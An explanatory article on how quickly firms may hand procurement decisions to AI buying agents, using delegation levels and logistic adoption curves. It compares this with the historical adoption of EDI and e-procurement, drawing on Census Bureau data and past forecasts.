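# How fast organizations hand purchasing and procurement decisions to AI agents

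## What it means to hand over a purchasing decision

Procurement is everything an organization does to obtain goods and services, from stating a need to paying the supplier. *Purchasing process models* (Bäckstrand, Suurmond and colleagues, 2019) notes that it is not unusual for an industrial firm to spend more than half of its turnover this way. For decades, software has handled much of the paperwork while people have made the choices. Some companies and public bodies now let buying agents make some of those choices too. A buying agent is an AI system that carries out purchasing steps by itself, using tools and accounts the organization gives it. It may read quotations, write to suppliers or enter an order in the company's software. How quickly organizations will hand purchasing decisions to these agents depends partly on what counts as a handover, which is easiest to work out by looking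 at a single ordinary purchase.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose two pumps in a factory's cooling circuit are wearing out. A maintenance engineer notices the falling pressure and has to decide whether to repair or replace them, and whether to do it now or at the next planned shutdown. The production manager, whose budget will cover the cost, agrees to replace them.

The engineer then writes the specification, which covers flow, pressure, materials and type of seal. A lot of money depends on these choices, though an engineer may be tempted to copy them from the plate on the old pump. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Pump Life Cycle Costs* (2001), pumping systems often last 15 to 20 years, and energy may dominate the lifetime cost of a pump that runs more than 2,000 hours a year. By the guide's formula for input power, moving 100 cubic metres of water an hour against a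 head of 30 metres (roughly, the height the pump must lift it) takes about 11.8 kilowatts with a 75% efficient pump and 13.6 with a 65% efficient one, given a 93% efficient motor. At 6,000 hours a year and an assumed €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the less efficient pump costs roughly €1,600 more a year to run, or €24,000 over fifteen years. Negotiating a lower price for a pump this size is unlikely to save as much.

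Next, a buyer in the purchasing department decides which suppliers to ask for quotes. A supplier the buyer overlooks has no chance of winning the order. Somebody then has to decide which of the returned quotes count. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a test task in which an AI agent receives eight quotes and must choose one of four suppliers for a purchase order. Only four of the quotes are current, approved and meant for this purchase. Two of the others are out of date, one is a cheaper draft and one belongs to a different order. The task also includes misleading delivery deadlines. In one example, the buyer's approved requirement allows at most ten days, while a supplier recommends allowing thirteen.

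The buyer then negotiates price, delivery, warranty and payment terms, and proposes a winner. Someone with a high enough approval limit (the largest sum a person or system may commit without someone else's consent) makes the award.

After the award, a clerk issues the purchase order from the enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the central software in which a company keeps its orders, stock, suppliers and accounts. Warehouse staff count the pumps and record the receipt. Accounts staff enter the invoice and release the payment if the order, receipt and invoice agree, a check called the three-way match. The remaining decisions mostly concern exceptions, such as whether to accept a pump with a dented housing or pay an invoice that is €40 too high.

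Textbooks divide the process at about the same place. Bäckstrand and colleagues compared 73 diagrams of the purchasing process. The one that teachers in their survey sent in most often, by Arjan van Weele, has a tactical part (specification, selection, contracting) and an operational part (ordering, monitoring, evaluation). Most of the choices are in the tactical part, and the operational part is largely passing and checking documents.

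*BPI Challenge 2019*, a public dataset from a multinational paint and coatings company, suggests that software has not fully taken over the document work. It covers 251,734 order lines handled by 607 people and 20 automated accounts. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay* (Porter, Masse and colleagues, 2019) examines the six most frequent activities that software performed on some lines and people on others. When people performed these activities, they generated 49% of all events in the log. Porter and colleagues assume that software could have done for every line what it did for some, which probably overstates what could be automated. Even so, the company had working automation and a great deal of clerical work left over.

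How much choice a purchase involves also depends on whether the company has bought the item before. Marketing textbooks such as Saylor Academy's *Organizational Buyer Behavior* distinguish three kinds of purchase. In a straight rebuy, the company reorders the same thing, and the purchasing department may handle it alone. In a modified rebuy, specifications or prices are open again, and several people may take part. In a new task, the company buys something for the first time. If the factory has a contract for this exact pump, ordering two more involves almost no decision, and an agent that places the order takes over only clerical work. If the engineer wants a more efficient model, placing the order completes a series of real choices.

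### Five levels of delegation

The delegation level of a buying agent is how much it may do alone. Five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Delegation level | What the agent may do | With the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Analyse and recommend | It ranks the quotations and flags a short warranty; the buyer does the rest |
| Prepare | Produce documents for a person to use | It drafts the order; the buyer edits and sends it |
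| Act after approval | Carry out a step once a person has agreed to that case | It holds the finished order until the manager approves, then sends it |
| Act within limits | Carry out cases that fit rules people wrote beforehand, and pass on the rest | It orders pumps under €5,000 from approved suppliers and refers dearer ones to the buyer |
| Act without case-by-case limits | Carry out every case in its general task | It keeps the factory in pumps, choosing suppliers and paying them; people read reports afterwards |

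Real systems do not always fit neatly into one level. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) includes a catalogue of business agents, one of which compares supplier bids and, by the catalogue's figure, automates more than 80% of bid analysis. This agent only advises, because its output goes to human decision-makers. In *Flowr* (2026), a system for supermarket chains, an agent weighs suppliers' prices, quality and reliability and drafts purchase orders. The drafts go to a person for approval and, at the same time, to another agent that transmits them. The system acts after approval only if the second agent waits for the person; otherwise, the person is checking orders that have already been sent. For the highest level, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which agents traded employees'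 personal belongings with no human in the inner loop. This illustrates the level but is not a case of procurement, because the goods belonged to the employees themselves.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this one back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The scales use terms inconsistently. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2 of one scale and the human user's role at level 3 of another.

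The scale with the human consultant comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), who argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each action, or let a weaker one run alone on a narrow task. Better models therefore do not speed up the handover by themselves, because someone in the organization has to raise the delegation level.

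An autonomy level describes what an agent is permitted to do, which can differ from what happens in practice. Feng and colleagues worry about approvers who fall into "meaningless rubber stamping". A manager who approves two hundred orders a day without opening them is no longer making the purchasing decisions. Something similar can happen even when an agent only advises. If it cuts forty possible pump suppliers to three, the buyer may never learn the names of the other thirty-seven.

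The statement that a company "uses AI in procurement" is not very informative. It is true of both a buyer who pastes quotations into a chatbot and a firm whose agents place thousands of orders overnight. Forecasts have the same problem. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, predicts that 90% of buying between businesses will be "AI agent intermediated" by 2028, but that phrase could cover any row of the table. A useful claim needs to give the step and the delegation level as well as the number.

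### Counting firms, orders and money

An adoption figure can measure different things. Firm share is the percentage of organizations in which agents handle some purchasing, order share is the percentage of purchase orders that agents handle, and spend share is the percentage of spending that they handle. Suppose 40 of 100 equal-sized firms each have a buying agent that handles 5% of the firm's orders, mostly small ones that make up 1% of its spending. The firm share is then 40%, the order share 2% and the spend share 0.4%. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline.

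In practice, the share of orders an agent handles can differ greatly from its share of the money, because purchases vary so much in size. In the paint company's data, Porter and colleagues found a median order line of €508 and a mean of €3,864. (The company rescaled the amounts before publication, which doesn't change their ratio.) An agent that handled every line up to the median would handle half of the lines but at most 6.6% of the money (half of 508/3,864), since none of those lines exceeds €508. Buyers call these small purchases tail spend, and they are an obvious place to try an agent because each mistake costs little.

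Another weakness of firm share is that it mostly measures starting, or having any use or pilot at all. Order share and spend share come closer to measuring scaling, the use of a technology across a large part of the work. If one buyer at the pump factory tries an agent on ten orders, the factory can truthfully answer "yes" in a survey. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, describe technologies that many firms acquire but few deploy widely. They call the distance between the acquisition and deployment curves an assimilation gap, and warn that a forecaster who counts acquisitions can badly misjudge a technology's prospects.

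### The curve that adoption tends to follow

Technologies that succeed usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The logistic curve puts this S-shape into one formula:

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(-r(t - m)))

Here S(t) is the share in year t, such as the order share of buying agents. K is the ceiling where the share finally settles, which may be well below 100%. The midpoint m is the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. The growth rate r sets the steepness. While the share is still far below the ceiling, it multiplies by about e^r each year, so r = 0.2 means growth of about 22% a year and r = 0.6 about 82%. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such curves to the spread of a new kind of seed across American farming districts and described the differences between districts using only origin, slope and ceiling.

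A convenient measure of speed is the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. To find it, set S(t) equal to a fraction p of K. Then 1 + e^(-r(t - m)) = 1/p, and solving for t gives

t = m + ln(p / (1 - p)) / r

The term p/(1 - p) is 9 when p = 0.9 and 1/9 when p = 0.1, so the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling at m - ln(9)/r and 90% at m + ln(9)/r. The climb from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln(9)/r, or about 4.4/r, regardless of the ceiling or midpoint. That is about 22 years when r = 0.2 and about 7 years when r = 0.6.

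For comparison, Grübler gathered 265 cases of technological, economic and social change in the United States in *Time for a Change* and found that the 10-to-90 time was most often between 15 and 30 years, which corresponds to r between about 0.15 and 0.29. Cars replaced horses in 12 years (r of about 0.37). A rate of 0.6 would therefore be fast, though a few of Grübler's cases took only a few years. The sample also leans towards successes because, as Grübler remarks, most inventions never spread, and nobody fits a curve to them.

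Far below the midpoint, S(t) is close to K e^(-rm) e^(rt). The ceiling K and the midpoint m enter only through the product K e^(-rm), so forecasters cannot estimate them separately from early figures and need other evidence for the ceiling. With r = 0.6, for example, a curve with a 20% ceiling looks almost the same at the start as one with an 80% ceiling and a midpoint 2.3 years later.

Earlier purchasing technologies are a sensible comparison for AI buying agents. Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the direct exchange of orders, invoices and similar documents between two companies' computers in an agreed format. E-procurement is buying through internet software, including catalogues and online auctions. Robotic process automation (RPA) repeats fixed steps in other programs, such as copying invoice data. All three had to win over the kinds of departments that buying agents now face, connect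 to the company's central records and pass its financial controls. Buyers often also had to persuade suppliers to take part.

The main difference is that these technologies mostly moved documents or followed fixed rules, whereas agents make choices. EDI can transmit the factory's order for pumps, but it does not decide which pumps to buy. Agents may spread faster because they can read quotations in almost any layout, so buyers and suppliers don't have to agree on a format first. They may also spread more slowly, because someone has to answer for a bad choice of supplier in a way that no one does for a garbled invoice. The adoption history of the older technologies is probably a fair guide for the steps after the award, but there is much less evidence for the specification and the award itself.

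## The adoption record of electronic data interchange

EDI is the oldest of the three earlier purchasing technologies and has the best official statistics. The U.S. Census Bureau has figures starting in 1999 for the share of manufacturers' output that customers order electronically. That share rises from under a fifth to about two-thirds and then levels off, so the data cover most of an adoption curve in business purchasing. However, the figures include more than EDI, and EDI automates only a small part of a purchase.

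### How an EDI order travels

Suppose the factory from the earlier example already trades by EDI with a pump maker. A planner releases an order for two pumps in the factory's ERP system. Translation software then converts the record into a standard message. In X12, the North American standard, a purchase order is message type 850, and one line of it might look like this:

`PO1*1*2*EA*1840**VP*CP100-30~`

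PO1 marks an order line. The next four fields are the line number (1), the quantity (2), the unit (EA, for "each") and the price (1840). The field after the price is empty. VP means that the seller's part number follows. Asterisks separate the fields, and the tilde ends the line.

The message usually travels over a value-added network, a private service that charges for carrying messages and holds them in electronic mailboxes, though companies can also use the open internet. The pump maker's software checks the message's format, returns an acknowledgement and enters the order in the company's system. The pump maker sends its shipping notice and invoice the same way. With these documents in its records, the factory's software can run most of the three-way match without anyone retyping a document.

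This works only if the two companies have first agreed on part numbers, units, delivery addresses and which optional fields to fill in. They normally also exchange test messages before the first real order. A shared standard shortens this work, but a company still has to do some of it again for each new partner. If the pump maker replaces a model and nobody updates the list of part numbers, the next order will fail or a clerk will have to handle it.

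Companies began exchanging order data between computers in the 1960s, often in formats of their own. American transport firms and shippers formed a committee in 1968 to agree on common messages, which published its first standards in 1975. The American National Standards Institute set up the X12 committee in 1979 to write standards for all industries. The United Nations' equivalent, EDIFACT, followed in 1987. By the time of the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2000*, X12 was the standard in North America and EDIFACT in Europe and most of Asia. The official series starts about twenty years after work on X12 began.

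### What the Census Bureau measured

The table gives electronic orders as a percentage of the value of all U.S. manufacturing shipments. Where the bureau later revised a figure, the last column gives the originally published figure.

| Year | Share of shipments (%) | First published as (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 18.1 | 12 |
| 2000 | 18.4 | |
| 2001 | 18.2 | |
| 2002 | 19.6 | |
| 2004 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
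| 2005 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| 2006 | 31.2 | |
| 2007 | 35 | |
| 2008 | 39 | |
| 2009 | 43 | |
| 2010 | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 2011 | 49.3 | |
| 2012 | 51.9 | |
| 2014 | 60.9 | |
| 2018 | 67.4 | 67.3 |
| 2019 | 67.8 | |
| 2023 | 67.6 | |

Two of these figures come from secondary sources. The 2014 share is from *The Rise of E-Commerce in Furniture Manufacturing and the Merchant Wholesale Trade*, a Home Furnishings Business trade article that cites the Census Bureau. The 2023 share is from *How much of B2B commerce is digital?*, an article by the software company Net Solutions that takes the figure from a table listed in the bureau's *2023 AIES Data Tables*. The 2001 share is calculated from the bureau's dollar totals.

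Manufacturers report these figures as sellers, but every shipment is also a purchase. The series therefore roughly measures the share of spending that is ordered electronically, so a plant that takes one electronic order a year adds almost nothing to it.

The Census Bureau's e-commerce series is a poor measure of EDI alone. The definition in the bureau's *2011 E-Stats* covers orders over the internet, private extranets, EDI networks and email. If a factory emails a pump order as an attachment and a clerk at the pump maker types it in, the order counts as electronic. The series also includes shipments between plants of the same company. The bureau's *Manufacturing, Not Online Shopping, Ranks No. 1 in E-Commerce* gives the example of a car assembly plant ordering components from a parts maker owned by the same company. In such cases, the plant may have no choice of supplier.

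The survey question was broader than the definition. According to the Census Bureau's *E-Commerce Questions for Legacy Annual Surveys and the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the manufacturing survey for 2022 asked about goods that customers ordered electronically or "whose movement was controlled or coordinated over electronic networks". The instructions beside the question mentioned only online orders. A plant manager who read only the question might have included pumps ordered by telephone and tracked online.

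In mid-2000, according to the Census Bureau, plants that took online orders mainly through EDI accounted for two-thirds of electronic shipments among the plants that responded, and plants that relied mainly on the internet accounted for only 5%. Electronic shipments were 18.4% of all manufacturing shipments, so EDI accounted for about 12% of the total. This figure is rough because it credits each plant's whole electronic trade to its main network.

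The Census Bureau asked wholesalers a separate question about EDI for longer. EDI carried 88% of their electronic sales in 2000 and, according to the bureau's *E-commerce 2010*, 70.7% in 2010. Over the same years, electronic sales grew from 7.7% to 20.2% of all their sales. Multiplying these percentages shows that EDI's share of all their sales roughly doubled, from about 6.8% to 14.3%, while other electronic channels grew faster. The comparison is approximate because the bureau changed its industry classification during the decade.

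### How far the figures moved afterwards

The first official estimate of electronic shipments in 1999 was 12% of manufacturing shipments, or $485 billion, according to the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *Census Bureau Surveys Online Business*. A year later the Census Bureau raised it to 18.1%, or $730 billion. The bureau had sent its first survey to plant managers but sent the second to its usual contact at each plant, typically someone in accounting. Some plants that had reported no electronic shipments for 1999 then reported large ones for 2000, and others did the reverse. The bureau contacted nearly 400 plants, and their corrections added almost $125 billion to the 1999 total. Recalculating its estimates for plants that had not replied added another $119 billion.

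Some wholesalers left EDI out of their 1999 answers although the instructions listed it, apparently because they did not think of it as electronic commerce. Correcting their figures added $48 billion. Respondents who have used a technology for years may have stopped noticing it, or may never have called it by the name on the questionnaire.

The Census Bureau continued to make smaller corrections. For 2002, about 5,000 plants that had reported electronic orders a year earlier reported none. Many had misread the question, and the Bureau's *E-commerce 2002 Highlights* describes an adjustment of about 10% to compensate. The 2005 share was 26.7% in its *E-commerce 2005* and 28.3% in its *E-commerce 2006*. In 2012, plants with about 5% of the value of shipments had no opportunity to report electronic orders, according to its *2012 E-Stats*. That may account for some of the nine-point jump between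 2012 and 2014.

None of this changes the broad picture, since no later revision was nearly as large as the one for 1999. But a forecaster working from two or three early data points could have been badly wrong because of the survey method alone.

### What a curve fitted in 2006 would have predicted

The logistic formula has a convenient rearrangement for estimating the growth rate r. If the share is S₁ in year t₁ and S₂ in year t₂, and the ceiling is K, then

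r = [ln(S₂ / (K - S₂)) - ln(S₁ / (K - S₁))] / (t₂ - t₁)

The share was 67.4% in 2018, 67.8% in 2019 and 67.6% in 2023, so 68% is a reasonable ceiling in hindsight. If S is the share and K is the ceiling, the natural logarithm of S/(K - S) was -1.014 in 1999 (from 18.1/49.9) and -0.165 in 2006 (from 31.2/36.8). The difference of 0.849 over seven years gives an annual growth rate, r, of about 0.12. The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is 4.4/r, or about 36 years.

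Starting from 2004 instead roughly doubles the estimated speed. With the revised share of 23.1% for that year, r is about 0.25 and the climb takes about 18 years. The Census Bureau's original figure of 23.4% gives an r of 0.24 and also about 18 years. The later start gives a faster estimate because the share barely moved between 1999 and 2002, a period that included a fall in total manufacturing shipments, and then rose by three to five points in most years.

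A forecaster in 2006 would also have had to guess the ceiling. The next table repeats both calculations with a ceiling of 100%, which would have seemed natural at the time, and extends each curve to later years.

| Years used | Ceiling | r | Years from 10% to 90% | Predicted 2008 | Predicted 2018 | Predicted 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2006 | 68% | 0.12 | 36 | 35% | 53% | 59% |
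| 1999 and 2006 | 100% | 0.10 | 43 | 36% | 61% | 72% |
| 2004 and 2006 | 68% | 0.25 | 18 | 40% | 64% | 67% |
| 2004 and 2006 | 100% | 0.21 | 21 | 41% | 84% | 94% |
| Actual | | | | 39% | 67% | 68% |

The two curves drawn through the 2004 and 2006 figures are only one percentage point apart in 2008, and both are close to the actual 39%. By 2018 they are twenty points apart. Two more years of data would hardly have helped a forecaster choose between them, and choosing the curve that rises to 100% would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2023. The forecaster needed to know how much trade would never move to electronic orders. That share was about a third of trade by value, but nobody had a good way to work this out in 2006.

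The best of the four fits uses the least data, only two years, and the correct ceiling. Its success owes as much to luck as to method. A forecaster who distrusted short runs of data, which is usually sensible, would have chosen the seven-year fit and predicted 53% for 2018, even with the correct ceiling.

A cruder estimate, which doesn't depend on choosing two years, is the time the share took to climb from 10% to 90% of a 68% ceiling, or from 6.8% to about 61%. It reached 61% around 2014. It was already far above 6.8% in 1999, so the climb took more than 15 years. It can hardly have reached 6.8% before the X12 committee began work in 1979, so the climb probably took less than 35 years. That range corresponds to r between about 0.13 and 0.29, and it is close to the 15 to 30 years that Grübler found most common for other technologies.

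Adoption looks slower in the wholesalers' figures, which isolate EDI, but the estimated speed depends just as much on the assumed ceiling. EDI's share of wholesalers' sales rose from 6.8% to 14.3% in ten years. If EDI was heading for all of those sales, r is 0.08 and the 10-to-90 time is about 53 years. If it was heading for a fifth of them, r is 0.16 and the time is about 28 years.

The national curve combines industries that adopted EDI at different times. Carmakers order parts to arrive just as the assembly line needs them, which is very hard to do on paper, and they took up EDI early. Transportation equipment, which includes carmaking, was already at 46% in 2000 but had reached only 54.1% in 2008, according to the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2008*. Over the same period, the share for all manufacturing more than doubled, and much of the fast growth between 2002 and 2008 came from other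 industries catching up. The share for transportation equipment then rose faster again, to 65% in 2010, according to the Census Bureau, and 80.7% in 2023, according to Net Solutions. Paper makers went from 9.8% in 1999 to 75.9% in 2018.

The plateau may not be permanent. The 2023 figure comes from a new survey with a reworded question, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2019 figure. Still, the electronic share grew by about three and a half percentage points a year between 2006 and 2012 but by almost nothing between 2018 and 2019, and the Census Bureau's *2019 E-Stats Report* (2021) records a fall in the dollar value of electronic shipments.

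### Why firms adopted EDI

Iacovou, Benbasat and Dexter (1995), in *Electronic Data Interchange and Small Organizations*, proposed the explanation that later researchers tested most directly. They argued that a small firm's adoption depends on its readiness (whether it has the money and computer skills), the benefits its managers expect, and external pressure, mainly from trading partners, who may ask, persuade or threaten. Small suppliers tend to have low readiness and little to gain, since they have little computing and send too few documents to save much, but a large customer can press them hard to adopt.

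The researchers applied the framework to seven small suppliers to the government of British Columbia. The government wanted its suppliers to use EDI, but only two of the seven were able to. A sample this small can show that the three factors are relevant, but not how much each one matters. The researchers advised large customers to explain the benefits, help pay for the equipment and be careful about forcing suppliers to adopt EDI.

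Van Heck and Ribbers (1999) applied the framework to 137 small and medium-sized Dutch firms in *The Adoption and Impact of EDI in Dutch SMEs* and found that pressure from business partners again helped to explain which firms adopted EDI. In *Empirical Test of an EDI Adoption Model*, Chwelos, Benbasat and Dexter (2001) put all three factors into one statistical model, using a survey of senior purchasing managers. Pressure, readiness and expected benefits all predicted whether a firm intended to adopt EDI, but expected benefits were considerably less important than the other two.

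That result is a little surprising, since one might expect a firm to buy a technology mainly because it is profitable. But the evidence has limits. The managers reported only their intentions, and firms don't always use even the technology they buy, as the assimilation gap described by Fichman and Kemerer shows. The researchers also chose managers for their experience with EDI, who may judge its benefits differently from people new to it. Even so, the finding fits how EDI works. A firm gains nothing from using it alone, and a supplier whose biggest customer insists on it may have little room to weigh costs and benefits.

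EDI saved money for at least one large buyer, the carmaker Chrysler. Mukhopadhyay, Kekre and Kalathur (1995), in *Business Value of Information Technology*, analysed about a decade of data from its assembly plants. Because the cars and production volumes also changed, they controlled for differences in volume, product mix, parts and engineering changes. Better exchange of information with suppliers saved about $60 per vehicle. Including savings from preparing and sending documents electronically, the total was over $100 per vehicle, or about $220 million a year.

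More than half of the saving thus came from better information rather than less paperwork, because Chrysler could plan better when it and its suppliers had the same up-to-date figures. However, the study measured Chrysler's gains, and a small supplier that had to buy software and connect to a network to keep Chrysler's business might have fared much worse. Iacovou and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, in which large customers had the benefits and the power to insist on adoption, while small suppliers bore much of the inconvenience.

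### What carries over to buying agents

Of the factors that affected EDI adoption, a company's readiness probably applies best to AI agents. EDI requires correct part numbers and an order system that can accept the messages. A buying agent can handle an untidy quotation, but it still needs the list of approved suppliers, the contract price and the current stock level. Some EDI users never connected the messages to their internal systems, so staff printed incoming orders and typed them in again. A company is in much the same position if its agent drafts orders that a buyer must copy into the ERP system.

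Trading partners will probably put less pressure on firms to adopt AI agents than they did with EDI. A company could not use EDI until its partner agreed to, whereas the pump factory can let an agent read emailed quotations without telling any supplier. The factory therefore does not have to connect its suppliers one by one, but it also has no partner pushing it to adopt agents, as reluctant firms did with EDI. A customer could threaten to stop ordering from a supplier that refused EDI, but a supplier has no comparable leverage over a customer that prefers human buyers. Competitors and software sellers may also press firms to adopt agents, but it is hard to judge from EDI how strong that pressure will be.

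Which purchases move first may matter more than either. EDI began with large, regular flows such as car parts, where a single link between two companies could carry a great deal of money, so its share of spending could be high while most firms still used paper. Buying agents may start with tail spend, the many small purchases, so that their share of orders runs well ahead of their share of spending. The 18 to 36 years from the Census figures are based on the value of purchases, so they may be too long an estimate for agents' share of orders and too short for their share of spending.

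The largest difference between EDI and AI agents is still that EDI transmits choices people have already made. Even with a 68% electronic share, people could have chosen every product, supplier and price.

EDI did, however, let companies hand over a narrower decision. In car assembly, planning software can work out from the production schedule how many brake parts the line needs and when, then send the order to a supplier under an existing contract without a person considering each order. That matches the "act within limits" level of delegation. The limits are tight because the contract fixes the supplier and usually the price, so the software decides only quantities and dates. Large companies have accepted this arrangement for decades, for orders worth much more than a pair of pumps. The EDI record contains no adoption history for the earlier step of deciding who gets the contract.

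## The adoption record of e-procurement and online marketplaces

With EDI, people still chose the supplier. In the late 1990s, software companies began to sell e-procurement systems, and entrepreneurs opened e-marketplaces, websites where many business buyers and sellers trade. Some of these could help with that choice by finding a factory a new supplier or having suppliers bid against one another. Their history is therefore a closer guide to AI buying agents than EDI's, at least for the steps before a contract is awarded.

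### Four ways to buy online

*Moving Procurement Systems to the Internet* (Davila, Gupta and Palmer, 2002) covers four kinds of e-procurement, which Alexander (2002) describes in an article for Stanford's business school. E-procurement software shows suppliers' catalogues to employees, so the maintenance engineer at the pump factory could order seals without going through a buyer. A market exchange is a website where many buyers and sellers trade at changing prices, and the factory might find an unfamiliar pump maker there. In an online auction, suppliers bid for the factory's order. A purchasing consortium combines many buyers' orders to negotiate a discount.

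None of the four handed much judgement to software. Catalogue software moved small choices from the purchasing department to other employees, who picked from suppliers the department had already approved. An auction could determine the supplier by rule if the buyer promised to take the lowest bid, but people still wrote the specification and decided who could bid.

Three researchers surveyed purchasing managers in the first quarter of 2001. According to the trade publication Datamation, 38% of respondents used at least one of four kinds of e-procurement, and another 13% planned to. Catalogue software was the most popular, with 43% using or planning to use it, followed by exchanges (24%), auctions (20%) and consortia (14%).

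The share of spending that went through e-procurement was far smaller, about 3% among organizations that used it. Alexander, who gives the number of managers as 168, puts the share at 2% of total purchases, possibly because that figure also covers companies that bought nothing this way. The managers expected the share to reach 11% within two years.

A separate mid-2001 survey by the National Association of Purchasing Management and the research firm Forrester found a similar gap between the share of firms buying online and the share of orders placed online. Datamation reports that 54% of buyers used the internet to purchase direct materials, which go into a company's own products. Those buyers placed only 9.8% of their direct-materials orders online.

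Most of the early spending was tail spend, such as office supplies, computers and maintenance goods. Palmer doubted that such purchases could justify the investment and warned that interest might drop considerably unless the software could soon handle inventory as well. Users reported saving 42% of the cost of processing a purchase, but even a large saving on each purchase can add up to little for the company overall.

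E-procurement probably did not reach the predicted 11% on time. Subtracting EDI sales from wholesalers' total electronic sales in the Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2004* leaves roughly the trade that e-procurement was supposed to win. That trade made up 2.1% of wholesalers' total sales in both 2003 and 2004. In 2004 the share was 4.4% for paper products, which include office supplies, and 1.3% for machinery. The comparison is loose, because wholesalers are only some of the suppliers that the managers bought from, and an order from catalogue software could reach a supplier as an EDI message. But a fivefold rise would probably have shown up in these figures.

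### Why buyers waited

Davila told Alexander that buyers were slow to start because they were "not just betting on the technology, but also on which technology." A company that was sure online buying would succeed could still lose its money if it connected its systems to an exchange and catalogue software became the standard instead. Davila and colleagues found no dominant design, and thought that several types of technology might survive, each serving a different part of the market.

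In one survey of e-procurement, companies fell into two groups. Aggressive adopters tried several systems at once, while conservative ones tried a single system on a small scale and waited to see which would prevail. The aggressive adopters also considered the technology less risky. The researchers expected adoption to speed up as these companies shared their experience, but the survey cannot show whether companies adopted the systems because they saw little risk or saw less risk after using them.

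The managers' concerns only partly support this explanation. Two of their top five, the lack of standards and uncertainty about which system suited them, fit the idea that choosing a system was a bet. Another, connecting the new software to their ERP systems, would have been a problem even with only one product on the market. Many also complained that too few suppliers took part.

Waiting turned out to be sensible for companies considering an online exchange, since most exchanges operating in early 2000 were gone by mid-2002. Companies choosing among AI buying agents face some of the same uncertainty, though less when the agent can deal with suppliers by email.

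### Scoring the forecasts of 2000

Professional forecasters expected much faster growth than the purchasing managers did. In 2000 Gartner predicted that online trade between businesses worldwide would grow from $145 billion in 1999 to $7.29 trillion in 2004, according to Datamation. Gartner expected e-marketplaces to carry $2.71 trillion of the 2004 total, or 37%. Forrester's *eMarketplaces Will Lead US Business eCommerce To $2.7 Trillion In 2004* predicted that e-marketplaces would carry 53% of the US total, or about $1.4 trillion.

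Gartner's numbers imply fiftyfold growth in five years. In the early part of a logistic curve, that corresponds to a growth rate r of about 0.78 a year, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 for electronic orders in American manufacturing.

The obvious yardstick is the Census Bureau's total for 2004, but the three figures count different things.

| | Gartner | Forrester | Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | World | United States | United States |
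| Which orders count | Orders taken over the internet, excluding proprietary networks | Orders between companies placed over the internet, in 13 supply chains for physical goods | Orders to manufacturers and merchant wholesalers over the internet or proprietary networks, including orders between plants of one company |
| Total for 2004 | $7.29 trillion (forecast) | $2.7 trillion (forecast) | $1.82 trillion (measured) |
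| Through e-marketplaces | $2.71 trillion | About $1.4 trillion | Not measured separately |

(The wording of Gartner's definition comes from 2001, as given in ClickZ's *Economic Downturn Slows B2B Commerce*.)

The Census Bureau's count is broader than both forecasters' because it includes private EDI networks, which they left out. It is also narrower in some ways, since it omits utilities, construction, and sales by agents, brokers and electronic markets.

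Forrester's forecast of $2.7 trillion was far too high. Even with EDI included, the actual total was $1.82 trillion, or two-thirds of the forecast. EDI carried 85% of merchant wholesalers' electronic sales in 2004, and if the same was true of manufacturers, only about $280 billion moved by other means, a tenth of the forecast. The fair figure lies between a tenth and two-thirds, because some EDI messages travelled over the internet and Forrester would have counted them.

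Gartner's total is harder to check because there is no official worldwide count. The total was 7% of all the sales Gartner expected worldwide. In the four American sectors that the Census Bureau surveyed, electronic orders between businesses were about 10% of sales including EDI and, on the same assumption about manufacturers, about 1.6% excluding it. It seems very unlikely that Gartner was right, because more than 60% of EDI trade would have had to move to the internet and the rest of the world would have had to keep up with the United States.

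The first year of data gave no sign that the forecast was too high. ClickZ reports Gartner's estimate that online trade between businesses reached $433 billion in 2000, nearly three times the 1999 figure, while slightly more than doubling would have met the forecast. In 2001 Gartner cut its forecast for 2004 to $6 trillion because of the economic downturn, and said that companies would leave their proprietary EDI systems more slowly than it had expected.

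Forrester's forecast for e-marketplaces was further off than its forecast for total online business trade. The Census Bureau did not count e-marketplaces separately, but its figures allow a rough upper limit. Agents, brokers and electronic markets together made about 10% of wholesale sales in 2002, which would be about $530 billion at 2004 levels. Adding the $280 billion of electronic orders outside EDI gives about $810 billion, well short of the $1.4 trillion Forrester forecast. Most of that $810 billion was probably not marketplace trade, since it includes sales by brokers who worked by telephone and sales through suppliers' own websites. The limit could miss marketplace orders sent by EDI, but there is no sign of a large shift, since EDI's share of wholesalers' electronic sales was 84.6% in both 2003 and 2004.

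Businesses placed a growing share of their orders electronically, as the manufacturing figures show, but for years they mostly used the older technology. Forrester had estimated each industry's marketplace trade from the nature of its products and its readiness, including how fragmented it was. As Forrester describes the method, it did not consider whether buyers were content with their existing suppliers. Forrester also relied on interviews with 80 executives at large companies, and more than 90% of firms described plans to trade online, but those plans were a poor guide to which channel they would use. Gartner's 2025 forecast that AI agents will intermediate 90% of business buying also specifies a channel, so it deserves more doubt than a forecast that purchasing will become more automated.

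### The collapse of the exchanges

The number of online exchanges grew from 280 at the end of 1999 to a peak of about 1,500 a year later, according to an early draft of *Shakeouts in Digital Markets* by Day and Fein. The final version, by Day, Fein and Ruppersberger (2003), followed the exchanges as they closed. Fein told InternetNews (*B2B or Boom 2 Bust?*) that only 43% of the independent exchanges in eight industries, ranging from electronic components and health care to groceries, survived from April 2000 to July 2002. That is a loss of about 31% a year. About 700 exchanges were left in all industries, according to Supply House Times' *Online B2B winners and losers*.

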